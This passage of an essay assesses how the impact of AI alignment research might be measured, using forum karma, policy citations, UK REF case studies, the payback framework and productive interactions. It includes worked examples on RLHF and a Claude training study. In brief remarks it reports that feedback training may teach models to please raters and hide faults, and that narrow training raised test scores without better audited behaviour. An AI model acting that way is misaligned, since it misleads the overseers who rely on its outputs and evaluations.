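Alignment research fits this system badly. Forum posts have no DOIs, and arXiv registers its DOIs with an agency other than Crossref, so Overton may miss references to either. Szomszor and Adie also found that the average reference in policy documents was about ten years old, and most alignment research is newer than that. Policy documents cite so few computer science papers that a reliable field average could not be calculated for most of the discipline's subfields and years.

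### Karma on the forums

Researchers publish work on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum as well as discussing it there, so an assessor might treat votes on these sites as a measure of the research itself. Readers vote posts up or down, and the total is a post's karma. Votes from users with a lot of karma count for more, and anyone can cast a strong vote, which is worth more than an ordinary one. If 20 new users give a post one point each and four long-standing users give it 8 points each, the post has 52 karma, and more than 60% of it comes from four people. Votes are anonymous, so an assessor can't check whether those four know anything about the subject.

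Forum users disagree about how well karma tracks impact. Sceptics point out that posts get more votes than their value justifies when they are introductory, well written, by a well-known author or on a subject everybody has an opinion about. Vote totals also rise as a forum grows, so 100 karma may mean less today than it did two years ago. And karma may understate the best work, if a post with 100 karma is worth more than five posts with 20 each. One reply is that some of these factors also increase impact, since a clear, widely shared post can influence more people. That seems right for the post itself but is less convincing for the research behind it, because a useful technique works equally well whether or not its inventor writes clearly.

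A regression from October 2025 provides some data on the effect of topic. It covers 189 articles posted on both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers are interested in charity and global problems as well as AI. The analyst sorted the articles by topic and estimated how much LessWrong karma went with each point of Effective Altruism Forum karma.

| Topic | Articles | LessWrong karma per 100 on the other forum |
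|---|---|---|
| AI safety, hypothetical | 71 | about 150 |
| AI safety, practical | 31 | 97 |
| AI safety, factual | 32 | about 80 |
| Productivity and rationality | 20 | 161 |
| Other causes | 11 | 34 |

(A sixth category, on doing the most good, had a figure of about 42.) Two AI safety articles that were equally popular on one forum could therefore differ almost twofold in popularity on the other if one was hypothetical and the other factual. A funder who ranked projects by LessWrong karma would favour the hypothetical ones. The sample is small, one person chose the categories, and the model has no intercept, which makes its fit hard to interpret. The model also compares the tastes of two audiences, so it can't be used to tell which audience judges research better.

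Publishing on forums has advantages regardless of how much karma a post gets. Authors can post a result the day it is ready instead of waiting for a conference, and critics can reply within hours, where later readers can see their objections. These comments are usually better evidence of quality than karma, because a commenter has to give a reason.

Critics say that forums lack the standards of rigour that machine learning has developed, so fashion and celebrity have too much influence on which research people admire. Researchers can then gain status by announcing a new research direction, coining a term or pleasing insiders, without establishing much. Many of them believe that the fate of the world depends on this work, which probably discourages some from publishing only to advance their careers. But sincere people can still overrate a famous author, and an assessor cannot use karma to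 correct for this.

### Citations in government documents

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on the risks of advanced AI and is written by experts for governments. A citation in it is evidence that people writing for officials thought the research worth using. Karma isn't evidence of this, because a post can get hundreds of votes without anybody outside the forum reading it. But the two measures are not fully independent, since some of the report's writers are AI safety researchers and may read the same forums.

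A citation in a policy report is weak evidence that a paper had an impact. The report's writers may cite the paper as background or to disagree with it, and officials may never read the page that cites it. The evidence would be stronger if a government told AI developers to run a particular test and cited the paper that introduced it. That would visibly link the research to a change in policy, though a policy change is still only a proxy for safer models.

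Think tanks make up about half of the sources in Overton, so if an AI safety non-profit cites its own research in a policy brief, the index could count this as a policy citation. Assessors should set such cases aside, as they would with self-citations in journals. Alignment is a small enough field to do this by hand. A few dozen government documents probably contain most of the citations that matter, and an assessor who reads the sentences around them will also find references to forum posts and preprints that the software misses.

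## Written case studies of impact in the UK Research Excellence Framework

In an impact case study, a university has to explain who used its research, what they changed and who benefited. This is more information than a citation in a government report provides. Universities submitted 6,781 case studies to the Research Excellence Framework (REF) in 2021, and the public database holds 6,361.

### How the exercise works

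Only UK universities and other higher education institutions can take part in the REF. They enter their departments in 34 subjects, including computer science and philosophy. The official guidance for the next exercise, REF 2029 (2025), sets a deadline of 24 November 2028. Panels will assess the submissions during 2029, and the results will affect funding from the academic year 2030–31. AI companies and independent non-profits can't submit, so much alignment research falls outside the REF whatever its impact.

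The impact chapter of the guidance (REF 2029, 2025) keeps the broad definition of impact from 2014. Almost any effect beyond academia counts, including "the reduction or prevention of harm, risk, cost or other negative effects". That suits alignment researchers, who aim to prevent harm. But the impact has to occur between August 2020 and July 2028, and panels give no credit for effects expected later. Suppose a university group designs a test for dangerous behaviour in AI models and a company adopts it in 2026. The university can claim credit for the change in the company's practice, but not for preventing a disaster that the test may avert in 2035.

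Every case study follows the same template:

- a summary of the impact, in about 100 words
- a description of the underpinning research, in about 600 words, with up to six references
- the details of the impact, in about 1,500 words, including how the research led to it and who benefited
- up to ten sources outside the university that could confirm the claims, such as public reports or statements from users

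The first three parts together can't exceed 2,200 words. Panels judge a case on this text and see the outside sources only if they ask for an audit. Auditors check the sources for some cases. A university can also submit a confidential case if the organisation concerned gives permission.

The research must have made a "distinct and material contribution" to the impact, meaning that the impact would not have happened, or would have been much smaller, without it. If the panel decides a case fails this test, it grades the case as unclassified, and the case earns nothing. The research must date from 2008 or later. It doesn't have to be a journal article, so a forum post could qualify if it met the REF's definition of research. Credit stays with the university where the staff did the work, even if they have since left for an AI company. Work done only by research students doesn't count.

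A university has to show that its research contributed to the impact, but it doesn't have to show that the research was the only cause. Several universities can claim the same impact if each made a distinct contribution, and the rules don't divide the credit between them. Adding up the benefits in all the case studies would therefore count some benefits more than once.

Panels of academics and people who use research outside universities then score each case for reach and significance. Imperial College London defines reach as the extent and diversity of the beneficiaries, and significance as how much their outcomes have improved. A treatment that saves the lives of a few dozen patients with a rare disease has high significance but low reach, while a small improvement to a spam filter that a billion people use has high reach but low significance. Scores run from one star for modest impact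 to four stars for outstanding impact.

### How stars become money

The number of case studies a department submits depends on its size. One with the equivalent of 30 full-time researchers submits three. If two of them get four stars and the third gets two stars, the department's impact profile is 67% four-star and 33% two-star. Only three-star and four-star work earns money, according to Birmingham City University's *How REF is measured*, so the third case study earns nothing.

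Impact is worth 25% of the overall result, so each of the three case studies is worth about 8.3%. Research outputs are worth 55%. If the department submits 75 papers, each paper is worth about 0.7%, and one case study counts about as much as 11 papers.

The REF guides the distribution of around £2 billion a year. If the money followed the REF's weights exactly, about £500 million a year would depend on case studies. Divided by the number of case studies universities submitted in 2021, that is roughly £74,000 a year for each one, for as long as the results apply. This gives universities a reason to pay for help with the writing, and many do.

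### What changes in 2029

The weight of impact rose from 20% to 25% in 2021, according to the NCCPE, a centre that promotes public engagement by universities. It will stay at 25% in 2029, while some weight will move from outputs to the research environment, which covers a department's strategy, culture and support for staff.

| Part of the assessment | 2014 | 2021 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research outputs | 65% | 60% | 55% |
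| Impact | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Research environment | 15% | 15% | 20% |

Two changes to the case study rules would help a small alignment group. REF 2029 drops the 2021 requirement that the underpinning research be of at least two-star quality, because it was burdensome and excluded some valuable local research. Departments with fewer than ten researchers can now submit one case study instead of two, so a group of eight would need only one clear success.

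Other changes are mostly administrative. The word limit replaces a five-page limit. Universities can continue a case study from an earlier REF if the impact has continued, and *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives* (Roberts, 2026) notes that they no longer have to flag such cases. In November 2026, REF 2029 (2026) announced that all four main panels, which oversee the subject panels, had agreed on shared criteria for the first time. Standards for medicine and for the arts had previously differed more.

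### What the 2021 case studies contain

Stevenson and colleagues used software to sort the 6,361 published cases into 79 topics, one of which was ethics and artificial intelligence. Most cases (72%) drew on publications from two or more fields. The underpinning papers were also cited more than average. In medicine and the life sciences, 9.7% of them were among the most-cited 1% in the world. The two-star rule, which kept weak research out, may partly explain these high citation rates.

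The average time from the start of the research to the end of the impact was about ten years, and about three years longer in the sciences than in the social sciences and arts. The first effects came earlier, so alignment funders need not wait ten years to see any. The average also depends on the REF's rules, which only allow universities to submit research and impacts from set periods. The time would be much shorter for a method that a company adopts within six months and abandons two years later.

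About a third of the cases (2,146) mentioned money or a return on investment. Stevenson and colleagues could not meaningfully combine these figures because universities expressed them so differently. One case might report a company's sales, another a saving to the health service and a third the size of a market. Readers can learn a lot from each case about how research came to matter, but they can't use the whole collection to calculate the country's overall return on its spending.

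### Selection, style and cost

In 2021, half of the impact submitted earned the top grade, "outstanding", and another 38% earned the next one. Universities choose which cases to submit, and the guidance tells them to pick their strongest examples and does not expect these to be representative. The grades therefore do not show that 88% of British research has a considerable impact.

Two departments might each have 30 researchers and 60 finished projects. In the first, three projects had a major impact and the rest had none. In the second, 20 had a major impact. If each department submits three excellent case studies, both get the same score, and the panel can't tell how often each department's projects succeed.

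Leaving out the failures is less of a problem if a few projects produce most of the total impact, as seems to be common. The three best cases may then cover most of what a department achieved, and reading about the failures would add little. But a funder of alignment research usually wants to know whether to support more projects of the same kind, which requires knowing about the failures too. It could keep the REF's template but choose the projects at random.

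Critics also suspect that panels reward good writing. In interviews by Watermeyer and Chubb, one member of a 2014 panel described impact as "so many words of persuasive narrative". A 2020 study tested this suspicion on case studies from the 2014 REF. The REF doesn't publish scores for individual case studies, but if all of a department's impact got four stars, each of its case studies must have too. From this, the researchers identified 124 case studies with four stars and 93 with one or two, and compared their language. They also read 175 case studies closely, 85 with high scores and 90 with low ones.

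| What the readers found | High-scoring cases | Low-scoring cases |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to specific groups, with evidence of reach and significance | 84% | 32% |
| A clear link between the research and the impact | 97% | 50% |
| Generally good corroborating evidence | 82% | 7% |
| A policy and also its implementation (policy cases only) | 42% | 17% |
| Inappropriate adjectives to describe the impact | 20% | 38% |

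Most of these differences are about substance at least as much as style. A university without evidence of a benefit can't describe one convincingly, however good its writers are. One low-scoring case study claimed credit for a large company's product only because the product resembled the researchers' prototype, and a panel would be right to mark that down.

Other differences are harder to defend. High-scoring cases in the social sciences, arts and humanities were easier to read. Across the exercise, high-scoring cases often simplified the path from research to impact and expressed less uncertainty than academics usually do. The study can't show whether the style raised the scores, since stronger impacts may be easier to write about. But universities that read it will conclude they should sound confident. This is a bad incentive for alignment research, where an honest author often has to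 write that a method may have reduced a risk by an unknown amount.

AI will probably make fluent writing less useful for judging case studies. Reichard (2026), in the talk *Why Using AI to Write REF2029 Impact Case Studies…*, warned that case studies written with AI may be more consistent but also generic, polished and vague. If every university can produce readable text, panels will have to rely more on specific facts, which would be an improvement.

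The last common complaint is about cost. The consultancy Technopolis estimated that the whole 2021 REF, including the assessment of papers, cost about £471 million, mostly in universities' staff time. If the results guide £2 billion a year for seven years, that is a little over 3% of the money. The funding bodies have tried to reduce the work for 2029, but the final guidance and panel criteria total about 531 pages, and Roberts expects that any savings may be fairly small.

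Defenders reply that the exercise changes universities for the better. After the 2014 REF, participants reported that they had become better at identifying and understanding their impact, and that the exercise had encouraged them to think more strategically. Some researchers worry that it also discourages curiosity-driven work, although university managers in the same study said they had too little evidence to tell. The evidence for both the benefits and the harms comes mostly from self-reports by people in universities. A stronger argument for case studies is that there is no good substitute.

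### Research that does harm

In 2018, Gemma Derrick and colleagues introduced the word "grimpact" for the harmful effects of research on society. The article that linked the MMR vaccine to autism is a clear example. It led parents in several countries not to vaccinate their children, and some of those children caught measles as a result.

The REF's definition of impact doesn't exclude harmful effects, since it isn't limited to benefits, but in practice they never appear in case studies. The template has no section for harm, and a university that has to pick its strongest examples won't pick a harmful one. Scores also can't be negative, so a department whose research produced one excellent treatment and one dangerous one could submit the first and get four stars, with no deduction for the second.

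The early plans for REF 2029 might have helped a little. The University of St Andrews told its staff that panels would assess impact for "rigour, reach and significance", where rigour referred to the responsible practices behind ethical impact. To limit change, REF 2029 kept the old template and the two old criteria, reach and significance. Universities may describe their responsible practices if they think this strengthens the case. Such a description would not record harm in any case, because careful and well-meaning researchers can also do damage.

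### A mock case study on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a good test of the template, because it is probably the most widely used product of alignment research and people still disagree about whether it did good. The best-known early paper is *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and five colleagues. People watched pairs of short video clips of an AI system controlling a simulated robot or playing a game, and chose the clip they preferred. A second model, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score r that predicted these choices:

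probability that a person prefers A to B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the model predicts that a person will choose A about 73% of the time. The AI system is then trained to get high scores from the reward model, so people don't have to watch everything it does. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which one person made in less than an hour, without anyone having to write a formula for a good backflip.

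The authors worked mainly at OpenAI and DeepMind, so no university could submit this case. If a British computer science department had done the work, a shortened version of its case study might look like this.

| Part of the template | Mock entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Teaching AI systems what people want |
| Summary | The department developed a practical way to train AI systems on human choices. Leading companies use it to make chatbots follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Hundreds of millions of people use these chatbots. |
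| Underpinning research | In 2017, the team showed that an AI system can learn complex behaviour from a person's choices between pairs of short clips, with feedback on less than 1% of what the system does. |
| Details of the impact | In 2022, OpenAI used the method to train InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions. People preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger. OpenAI then used the method for ChatGPT, and other companies adopted it for their own chatbots. |
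| Corroborating sources | OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which cites the 2017 work; OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT; statements from two other developers |

This case would score at the top for reach because its beneficiaries live in almost every country and include students, programmers, doctors and office workers. It would probably score well for significance too, because the department can cite a measured improvement in what users got.

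The link to the research is debatable. In the department's favour, OpenAI's comparison isolates the effect of the training fairly well, and the company said where the method came from. But researchers had been training AI systems on human judgements for years before 2017, and InstructGPT also used a different technique, learning from example answers written by people. Chatbots also depend on the transformer and on huge amounts of text and computing power, none of which came from the department.

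A panel would probably still accept the case. It only has to decide that the department's contribution was distinct and material, and it does not lower the score for other people's contributions. The template asks the department to acknowledge other important research, but not to estimate how soon somebody else would have found the same method. The case could therefore get four stars whether the work brought the benefits forward by six months, because a rival team was close behind, or by perhaps several years, because nobody else was.

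The larger problem is that people dispute whether the work reduced risk at all. Its supporters argue that it gave developers a basic way to make models do what people ask, and gave researchers something to build on. Christiano defended it in 2023, arguing in part that a simple method had to work before anyone could study harder ones. He also thought that holding it back would have hidden what models could do and made later progress more sudden.

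Critics reply that feedback training turned unreliable text generators into products people would pay for. The success of ChatGPT brought in money and competitors, which left less time to solve the harder safety problems. Some also worry that the method trains models to please their raters, which could make faults harder to notice.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe would have been 10% without feedback training. Better control over models lowers it to 8%, but losing two years of preparation raises it to 11%, so the research has made the world more dangerous. If the lost time adds only one percentage point instead of three, the chance is 9% and the research has made the world safer. The case study would be identical in both situations, with the same users, sources and star rating.

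The department could mention the dispute, but it has only about 1,500 words to describe the impact in detail and a financial reason to leave out criticism of its own case. Critics cannot submit a reply. The guidance also asks universities to write case studies that panels can judge without outside material or members' prior knowledge, so a panel member who knows the dispute well has little reason to raise it.

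## The payback framework for following projects from grant to benefit

An assessor using the payback framework starts from a grant and follows it forwards, whether or not anything came of it. For a REF case study, by contrast, a university picks one of its best results and explains where it came from. Martin Buxton and Stephen Hanney of Brunel University developed the payback framework in the mid-1990s to assess research funded by the British Department of Health. According to *Four centuries on from Bacon*, an article on health research systems, HEFCE told Parliament that it had drawn heavily on earlier impact studies when it designed the REF, and gave work with the payback framework as one of two examples.

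Hanney (2026) recalls in *Steve Hanney Introduction and role of impact assessment* that researchers in many countries have applied the framework for 30 years. Raftery, Hanney and colleagues (2016) found in *Models and applications for measuring the impact of health research* that it was still the most widely used approach in their field. *Supporting evidence-informed policy*, for example, applies it to the economic studies behind Thailand's decisions about which drugs to pay for. Despite the framework's name, assessors don't have to put a money value on the benefits.

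### From topic to final outcome

The framework consists of a sequence of stages and a list of benefits. The stages run from 0 to 6, with two "interfaces" where researchers deal with funders or with people who might use the results. The table applies the framework to a trial of stroke care that Hanney, Buxton and colleagues (2007) describe in *An assessment of the impact of the NHS Health Technology Assessment Programme*.

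| Step | What it covers | The stroke trial |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 0: topic | Somebody identifies a question worth studying | Doctors disagreed about how hospitals should organise stroke care |
| Interface A: selection | Funder and researchers turn the question into a project | The funder invited bids to compare different approaches |
| Stage 1: inputs | Money, staff and existing knowledge | About £500,000 |
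| Stage 2: process | The research itself | A randomised comparison of stroke units, general wards with specialist support, and care at home |
| Stage 3: primary outputs | Publications and other new knowledge | Two papers in *The Lancet* and two in *Stroke*, showing that stroke units did best |
| Interface B: dissemination | Findings reach possible users | Reviewers of the medical evidence included the trial |
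| Stage 4: secondary outputs | New policies and products | Authors of British and American guidelines cited it |
| Stage 5: adoption | Practitioners and the public change what they do | Stroke units became widespread |
| Stage 6: final outcomes | Effects on health and the economy | Probably fewer deaths |

Projects don't have to pass through the stages in order. Doctors who take part in a trial may change their practice before anyone publishes the results, and a finding can raise a new question that sends researchers back to stage 0.

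The word "probably" in the last row is reasonable because the trial measured deaths. If stroke units prevented 5 deaths per 100 patients (an invented figure) and 10,000 more patients a year went to one, there would be 500 fewer deaths a year. But Hanney and colleagues think hospitals were probably moving towards stroke units anyway, so nobody knows how much of the benefit came from the trial.

### Five kinds of benefit

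Buxton and Hanney's categories make assessors look for more than papers and cures:

- Knowledge, mainly in publications.
- Benefits to future research, such as better-chosen topics, trained researchers and the skill to use other people's findings.
- Policy and product development. Policy includes national guidelines, a hospital's own rules and the curriculum of a medical school. Products belong in the same category because somebody has to adopt a policy or a product before anyone benefits from it.
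- Health and the health service, including cheaper or fairer care as well as better health.
- The wider economy, such as profits from a new device or fewer working days lost to illness.

The last two categories can overlap. If a treatment gets a nurse back to work a month early, an assessor could count the recovery as a health benefit and the extra month of work as an economic one, but adding them together might count part of the same benefit twice.

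### How assessors fill it in

Most assessors begin with a survey of lead researchers, because it is cheap and can cover every project. They check the answers against documents such as the funder's files, citation databases and clinical guidelines. For a few projects they also conduct interviews and write a case study, which takes much longer. *The feasibility of determining the impact of primary health care research projects* reports a small trial on four Australian projects that involved two to four interviews for each.

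Assessors can then score each category. Hanney and colleagues had two people score every case separately. Their agreement was good overall but lowest for policy and practice, the categories funders probably most want to compare.

For policy, the assessors asked at what level policymakers had considered the research and how much it had influenced them. Hanney and colleagues suggest multiplying the two scores instead of adding them. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 4. A national committee considers one project (4) but isn't influenced by it (0), while a regional health authority considers another (2) and is somewhat influenced by it (2). Adding the scores gives both projects 4 points. Multiplying them gives the first project 0 and the second 4, which is fairer because the first had no influence.

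They are more cautious about combining all the categories into one total, because people would first have to agree how many publications are worth one change in policy. A profile with a separate score for each category avoids this.

### England's Health Technology Assessment programme

The stroke trial was part of the Health Technology Assessment programme, which has funded research for the National Health Service (NHS) since 1993. The programme often pays for work that companies have little reason to fund, such as trials of counselling or physiotherapy. It commissioned Hanney and colleagues to assess its first ten years.

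Of 258 projects due to finish by June 2003, they left out 38 on research methods, 10 that the programme had discontinued and 6 that did not require a publication, leaving 204. In 2005 they sent a questionnaire to the lead researchers and got 133 replies (65%).

| Type of project | Replies | Claimed an effect on policy | Claimed an effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| New research, mostly trials | 38 | 66% | 45% |
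| Reviews and modelling of existing evidence | 47 | 57% | 21% |
| Reports for NICE | 48 | 96% | 60% |
| All | 133 | 73% | 42% |

*Assessing the impact of England's National Health Service R&D Health Technology Assessment* (Raftery, Hanney and colleagues, 2009) summarises the results. Including effects that researchers only expected raises the shares to 85% for policy and 64% for behaviour, but a funder should give expected effects much less weight.

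The 96% is less impressive than it looks because NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments to offer, needed these reports to make its decisions and so was almost certain to consider them. At least one researcher also claimed an effect on policy even though NICE's decision was inconsistent with the report's findings.

The 71 projects that did not reply also make the true share uncertain. It would be 48% if none of them had affected policy and over 80% if all of them had. According to the programme's records, these projects had produced fewer journal articles on average than the others (1.13 against 1.43), so the true share is probably below 73%.

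Hanney and colleagues then wrote 16 case studies. They grouped the projects by type and apparent impact (high, medium or low) and picked at random within each group. This is an advantage over the REF, because weak projects had a chance of selection. The sample was not perfectly random, since the team replaced a few projects whose leaders declined or could not be reached.

Eleven of the 16 had some effect on national policy. One was a £69,000 review of treatments for indigestion. Its leader later became technical lead of the group that wrote NICE's guidelines on the subject, which drew heavily on the review. The review did influence the guidelines, but its leader's role makes their citations of it weak evidence that independent experts valued the work. Citations in American recommendations are better evidence.

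The case studies were much less informative about the later stages. Even after the interviews, Hanney and colleagues could get few measurements of changes in what doctors did, and even fewer of patients' health.

### Results from 36 programmes

Hanney, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2017) collected similar assessments in *The impact on healthcare, policy and practice from 36 multi-project research programmes*. The programmes ranged from 8 to 178 projects, and 16 of the 36 assessments used the payback framework at least in part. The table shows the share of a programme's projects that had each kind of impact.

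| Kind of impact | Programmes with a figure | Median share of projects | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 31 | 35% | 5–100% |
| Practice | 17 | 32% | 10–69% |
| Policy and practice combined | 3 | 64% | 60–67% |
| Health or health services | 12 | 27% | 6–48% |

The range shows that 35% would be a poor benchmark for an alignment funder's own grants. A programme that produces reports for a committee that is waiting for them should score near 100%, while 10% might be a good result for a programme of laboratory research. The medians also give every programme the same weight, although a single success adds 12.5 percentage points in a programme with 8 projects.

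The review is more useful for identifying what is associated with impact. Programmes tended to have more impact when users helped to shape the research. Hanney gives an extreme example from a joint Ghanaian and Dutch programme. People who could use the results in their own jobs started 18 of its studies, and 17 of these led to action. This doesn't prove that involving users causes impact, because people may mainly start studies on questions where they are already able to act.

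### Reliance on what researchers report

Researchers were the main source of evidence for many of these figures, since 21 of the 36 assessments surveyed them. They have a reason to exaggerate, and they may also not know what happened. Raftery and colleagues' 2016 review describes a survey of people who had written summaries of medical evidence. Twelve gave examples of an effect on practice or services, but most of those surveyed did not know whether there had been one.

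Hanney and colleagues tested whether researchers had exaggerated their impact. They scored each of their 16 cases twice, first using the questionnaire and existing records, then again after the interviews and document checks. The two sets of scores agreed reasonably well, so they concluded that most researchers had not exaggerated.

This is somewhat reassuring, but the test was not very strict. Much of the new information came from the same researchers, because the team had no time or money to interview independent people as it had planned. Some projects also had further impact between the two rounds, so a researcher who exaggerated in 2005 could have looked honest in 2006 because the claimed impact had happened by then.

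The assessors were not entirely independent either. The programme paid for the study, one author became director of the centre that ran the programme, and Buxton and Hanney were using their own framework. The assessors disclosed all of this and had an outside advisory group.

### The pull towards a straight line

Critics also object to treating the project as the unit of analysis, a practice some call the "project fallacy". Policies usually change because of many studies, together with money, politics and public pressure. An assessor who starts from one grant and looks for its effects will tend to find them, and may not notice other studies that reached similar conclusions.

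Hanney and colleagues reply that the stages are a way to organise evidence and were never meant to capture all the complexity of how research influences policy. They add that starting from projects keeps an assessment focused and makes it easier to find out whether a grant contributed anything. Raftery and colleagues accept that this approach may exaggerate a project's effects, but argue that it shows where there is an impact to examine in more detail.

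These replies are convincing if the assessor claims only that the research contributed to the benefits, but less so if a funder adds up the successes and treats them as the return on its money. The approach can also miss effects that no single project had. The Health Technology Assessment programme may have persuaded British officials and academics to take cost-effectiveness more seriously, but measuring this was not part of the study. An alignment funder whose main achievement was to make a neglected topic respectable would have the same problem. Informal contacts between researchers and users are also easy to miss.

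### Tracing backwards

The alternative is to start from a useful result and look for the research behind it. Two American studies from the 1960s show how much the findings can depend on how far back one looks.

In Project Hindsight, the US Department of Defense examined 20 weapons systems and identified about 700 research and development "events" that made them possible. Sherwin and Isenson reported the results in *Science* in 1967, classing 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3% of all events were basic research with no practical aim. The investigators looked back about 20 years, mostly to the end of the Second World War.

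The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, then paid for a study called TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science, 1968). The study traced the history of five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, back 50 years or more. It classed about 70% of the key events as research without a practical mission. Such research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation, a period that Hindsight mostly did not cover.

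An innovation might have ten key events, seven of them basic discoveries made 25 years earlier and three of them engineering advances from the last decade. Basic research would then account for none of the events in a 20-year window and 70% in a 50-year window. The two studies differed in subject as well as period, and weapons and contraceptives may depend on basic science to different degrees. Both studies counted events, which gives a minor refinement the same weight as a major discovery.

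The same problem would arise in alignment research. An assessor who traced the training of a 2026 chatbot back five years would miss the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. Going back ten years would include that paper but still miss Yudkowsky's early writing.

Backward tracing lets the assessor start with something that definitely happened and consider all its causes. But, like REF case studies, it leaves out research that led nowhere. Hanney and colleagues also doubted that anyone could apply the method across a programme as varied as theirs.

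### An alignment example

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a document about how Claude should act and why. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tested on older Claude models which kinds of training carry over to new situations. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

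The payback categories fit this research if safety replaces health.

| Category | What would count | Where the evidence would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A finding about which training carries over | The paper, and attempts by others to repeat the result |
| Future research | New experiments that build on it | Later papers, and interviews with their authors |
| Policy and products | A change in how a company trains its models | The company's training records |
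| Safety | Fewer harmful actions by models in use | Incident records from before and after the change |
| Wider economy | More business from customers who want reliable models | Sales records and customer surveys |

An assessor can fill in stages 2 and 3, the experiments and their findings, from the paper. For stages 0 and 1, Anthropic would have to explain why it chose the topic and what the work cost.

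Stage 4 is harder to assess. Anthropic published its current constitution in January 2026, four months before the paper came out, and said it used the constitution in training. The paper may therefore have supported a decision the company had already made, or early results from the experiments may have led to that decision. Only internal records could show whether the results or the decision came first.

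Adoption (stage 5) could be very quick because the researchers and the people who train the models work for the same company. The Ghanaian studies similarly involved users from the start. But outsiders can't check adoption as easily as they can count stroke units, unless the company tells them how it trained each model.

The chain stops at stage 6. The stroke trial measured deaths among real patients, so an assessor who knows how many hospitals opened stroke units can estimate the benefit. Kutasov and colleagues measured behaviour in tests, so an assessor could not calculate how much harm the new training had prevented, even with complete records of which models got it. Inferring this from test scores would be risky, because in their own audits one kind of training improved the test score without improving behaviour more generally.

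In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier finding by Kutasov and colleagues that some kinds of training carry over better than others, but it is a good reason not to assume that a success at stage 3 leads to safer models at stage 6.

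An assessor would then have to decide what score to give for safety. Wooding and colleagues had the same problem when they applied the framework to 16 arthritis research grants. When they found no evidence of a benefit, they often couldn't tell whether there had been no benefit or just no record of one. For *Teaching Claude Why*, the assessor should leave the safety score blank, because a zero would imply that somebody had looked for a benefit where one would have shown up and found none.

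## Productive interactions between researchers and users

When assessors cannot measure final benefits, as was the case for *Teaching Claude Why*, they can instead record the interactions between researchers and the people who might use their work. The European Union funded a project to develop this approach, SIAMPI (Social Impact Assessment Methods through the study of Productive Interactions), which ran from 2009 to 2011 and was coordinated by Jack Spaapen of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences. In *Introducing ‘productive interactions’ in social impact assessment*, Spaapen and van Drooge (2011) attribute the difficulty of measuring impact partly to long delays and multiple causes. They propose studying the interactions that come before an impact, and using evaluation mainly for learning instead of judging.

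### What counts as productive

The project's results are in a report by Barker, Cox and colleagues (2011), *Final report on social impacts of research*, which sorts interactions into three kinds:

- Direct interactions are personal contacts, such as meetings, phone calls and emails.
- Indirect interactions go through something that carries the knowledge, such as an article, a film, an exhibition or a model.
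- Financial interactions involve money or help in kind, such as a research contract or a loan of equipment.

One relationship often includes all three. An academic might take a consulting fee from a ministry, write a report that officials read, and meet them to discuss it.

An interaction is productive if it leads somebody to change what they do. Barker and colleagues include changes by researchers, such as a new research agenda, but reserve the term "social impact" for changes by users. They also give a narrower definition, in which users must make some effort to apply the research to a social goal. Burghardt's (2022) guide for Erasmus University, *Productive interactions/SIAMPI*, uses the narrower definition.

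Suppose an alignment researcher's talk leads engineers at an AI company to add a new check before each release. The interaction was productive, even though nobody knows yet whether the check works. It would have been only a contact if the engineers had enjoyed the talk and carried on as before. An assessor therefore can't identify productive interactions by counting meetings. The SIAMPI procedure is to list the main channels between researchers and users, interview both sides about what changed, and then look for evidence that connects the channels to the changes.

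### What the case studies found

Barker and colleagues tried this in four fields: nanotechnology in France and the Netherlands; health research in the Netherlands; computing in Britain, the Netherlands and EU programmes; and the social sciences and humanities in Britain and Spain.

In the clearest success, a British research centre adapted marketing techniques for the fire services in Wales. The number of grass fires fell, and the investigators could attribute the fall to the techniques. Researchers from the same centre also brought together communities in Argentina that disagreed about mining. The talks were unprecedented, but it was too early to tell whether mining practices would change. Both projects count as productive because they led people to behave differently, but only the Welsh one had a measured benefit.

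The investigators expected nanotechnology researchers to be building links with future users, but they rarely found this. Scientists doing basic research dealt mostly with other research groups, and the more applied groups dealt with industry. Theoretical alignment research is probably similar, since its first users are usually other alignment researchers. An assessor who counted only contacts with companies and governments would conclude that the research had no users.

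Computing projects often involved users from the start, and two British universities employed staff to recruit them. Impacts still commonly took 5 to 10 years, and Barker and colleagues concluded that good conditions for interaction don't guarantee any impact. Interaction isn't always necessary either, because they found research that had an impact without users responding to the researchers.

The health studies exposed a gap in the definition. Many of the impacts were small adjustments, or cases where the findings largely confirmed existing policy. If a study confirms that a policy is sound, officials may do nothing differently, although they now have better grounds for it. The same would happen if a government institute tested an AI model, found no serious fault, and the company released it as planned. An assessor who applied the definition strictly would record no productive interaction,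 even though the test was useful.

The investigators also had trouble getting data. Researchers mostly kept records of traditional outputs such as papers, so the investigators couldn't compare different channels systematically. In two of the three departments studied at a Dutch medical centre, they could interview only the researchers. One user recognised the research's influence only through an interview. The influence may have been real, but an interviewer can also persuade someone to see influence that wasn't there, so assessors should look for documents from the time.

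### The Dutch national protocol

The idea entered Dutch research evaluation through *Evaluating the societal relevance of academic research* (2010), a guide that supplemented the national protocol for 2009–2015. The guide came from Evaluating Research in Context (ERiC), a partnership of Dutch research organisations whose members also coordinated SIAMPI. It treats interaction as evidence of future impact because a group that already works with users is more likely to have an impact eventually.

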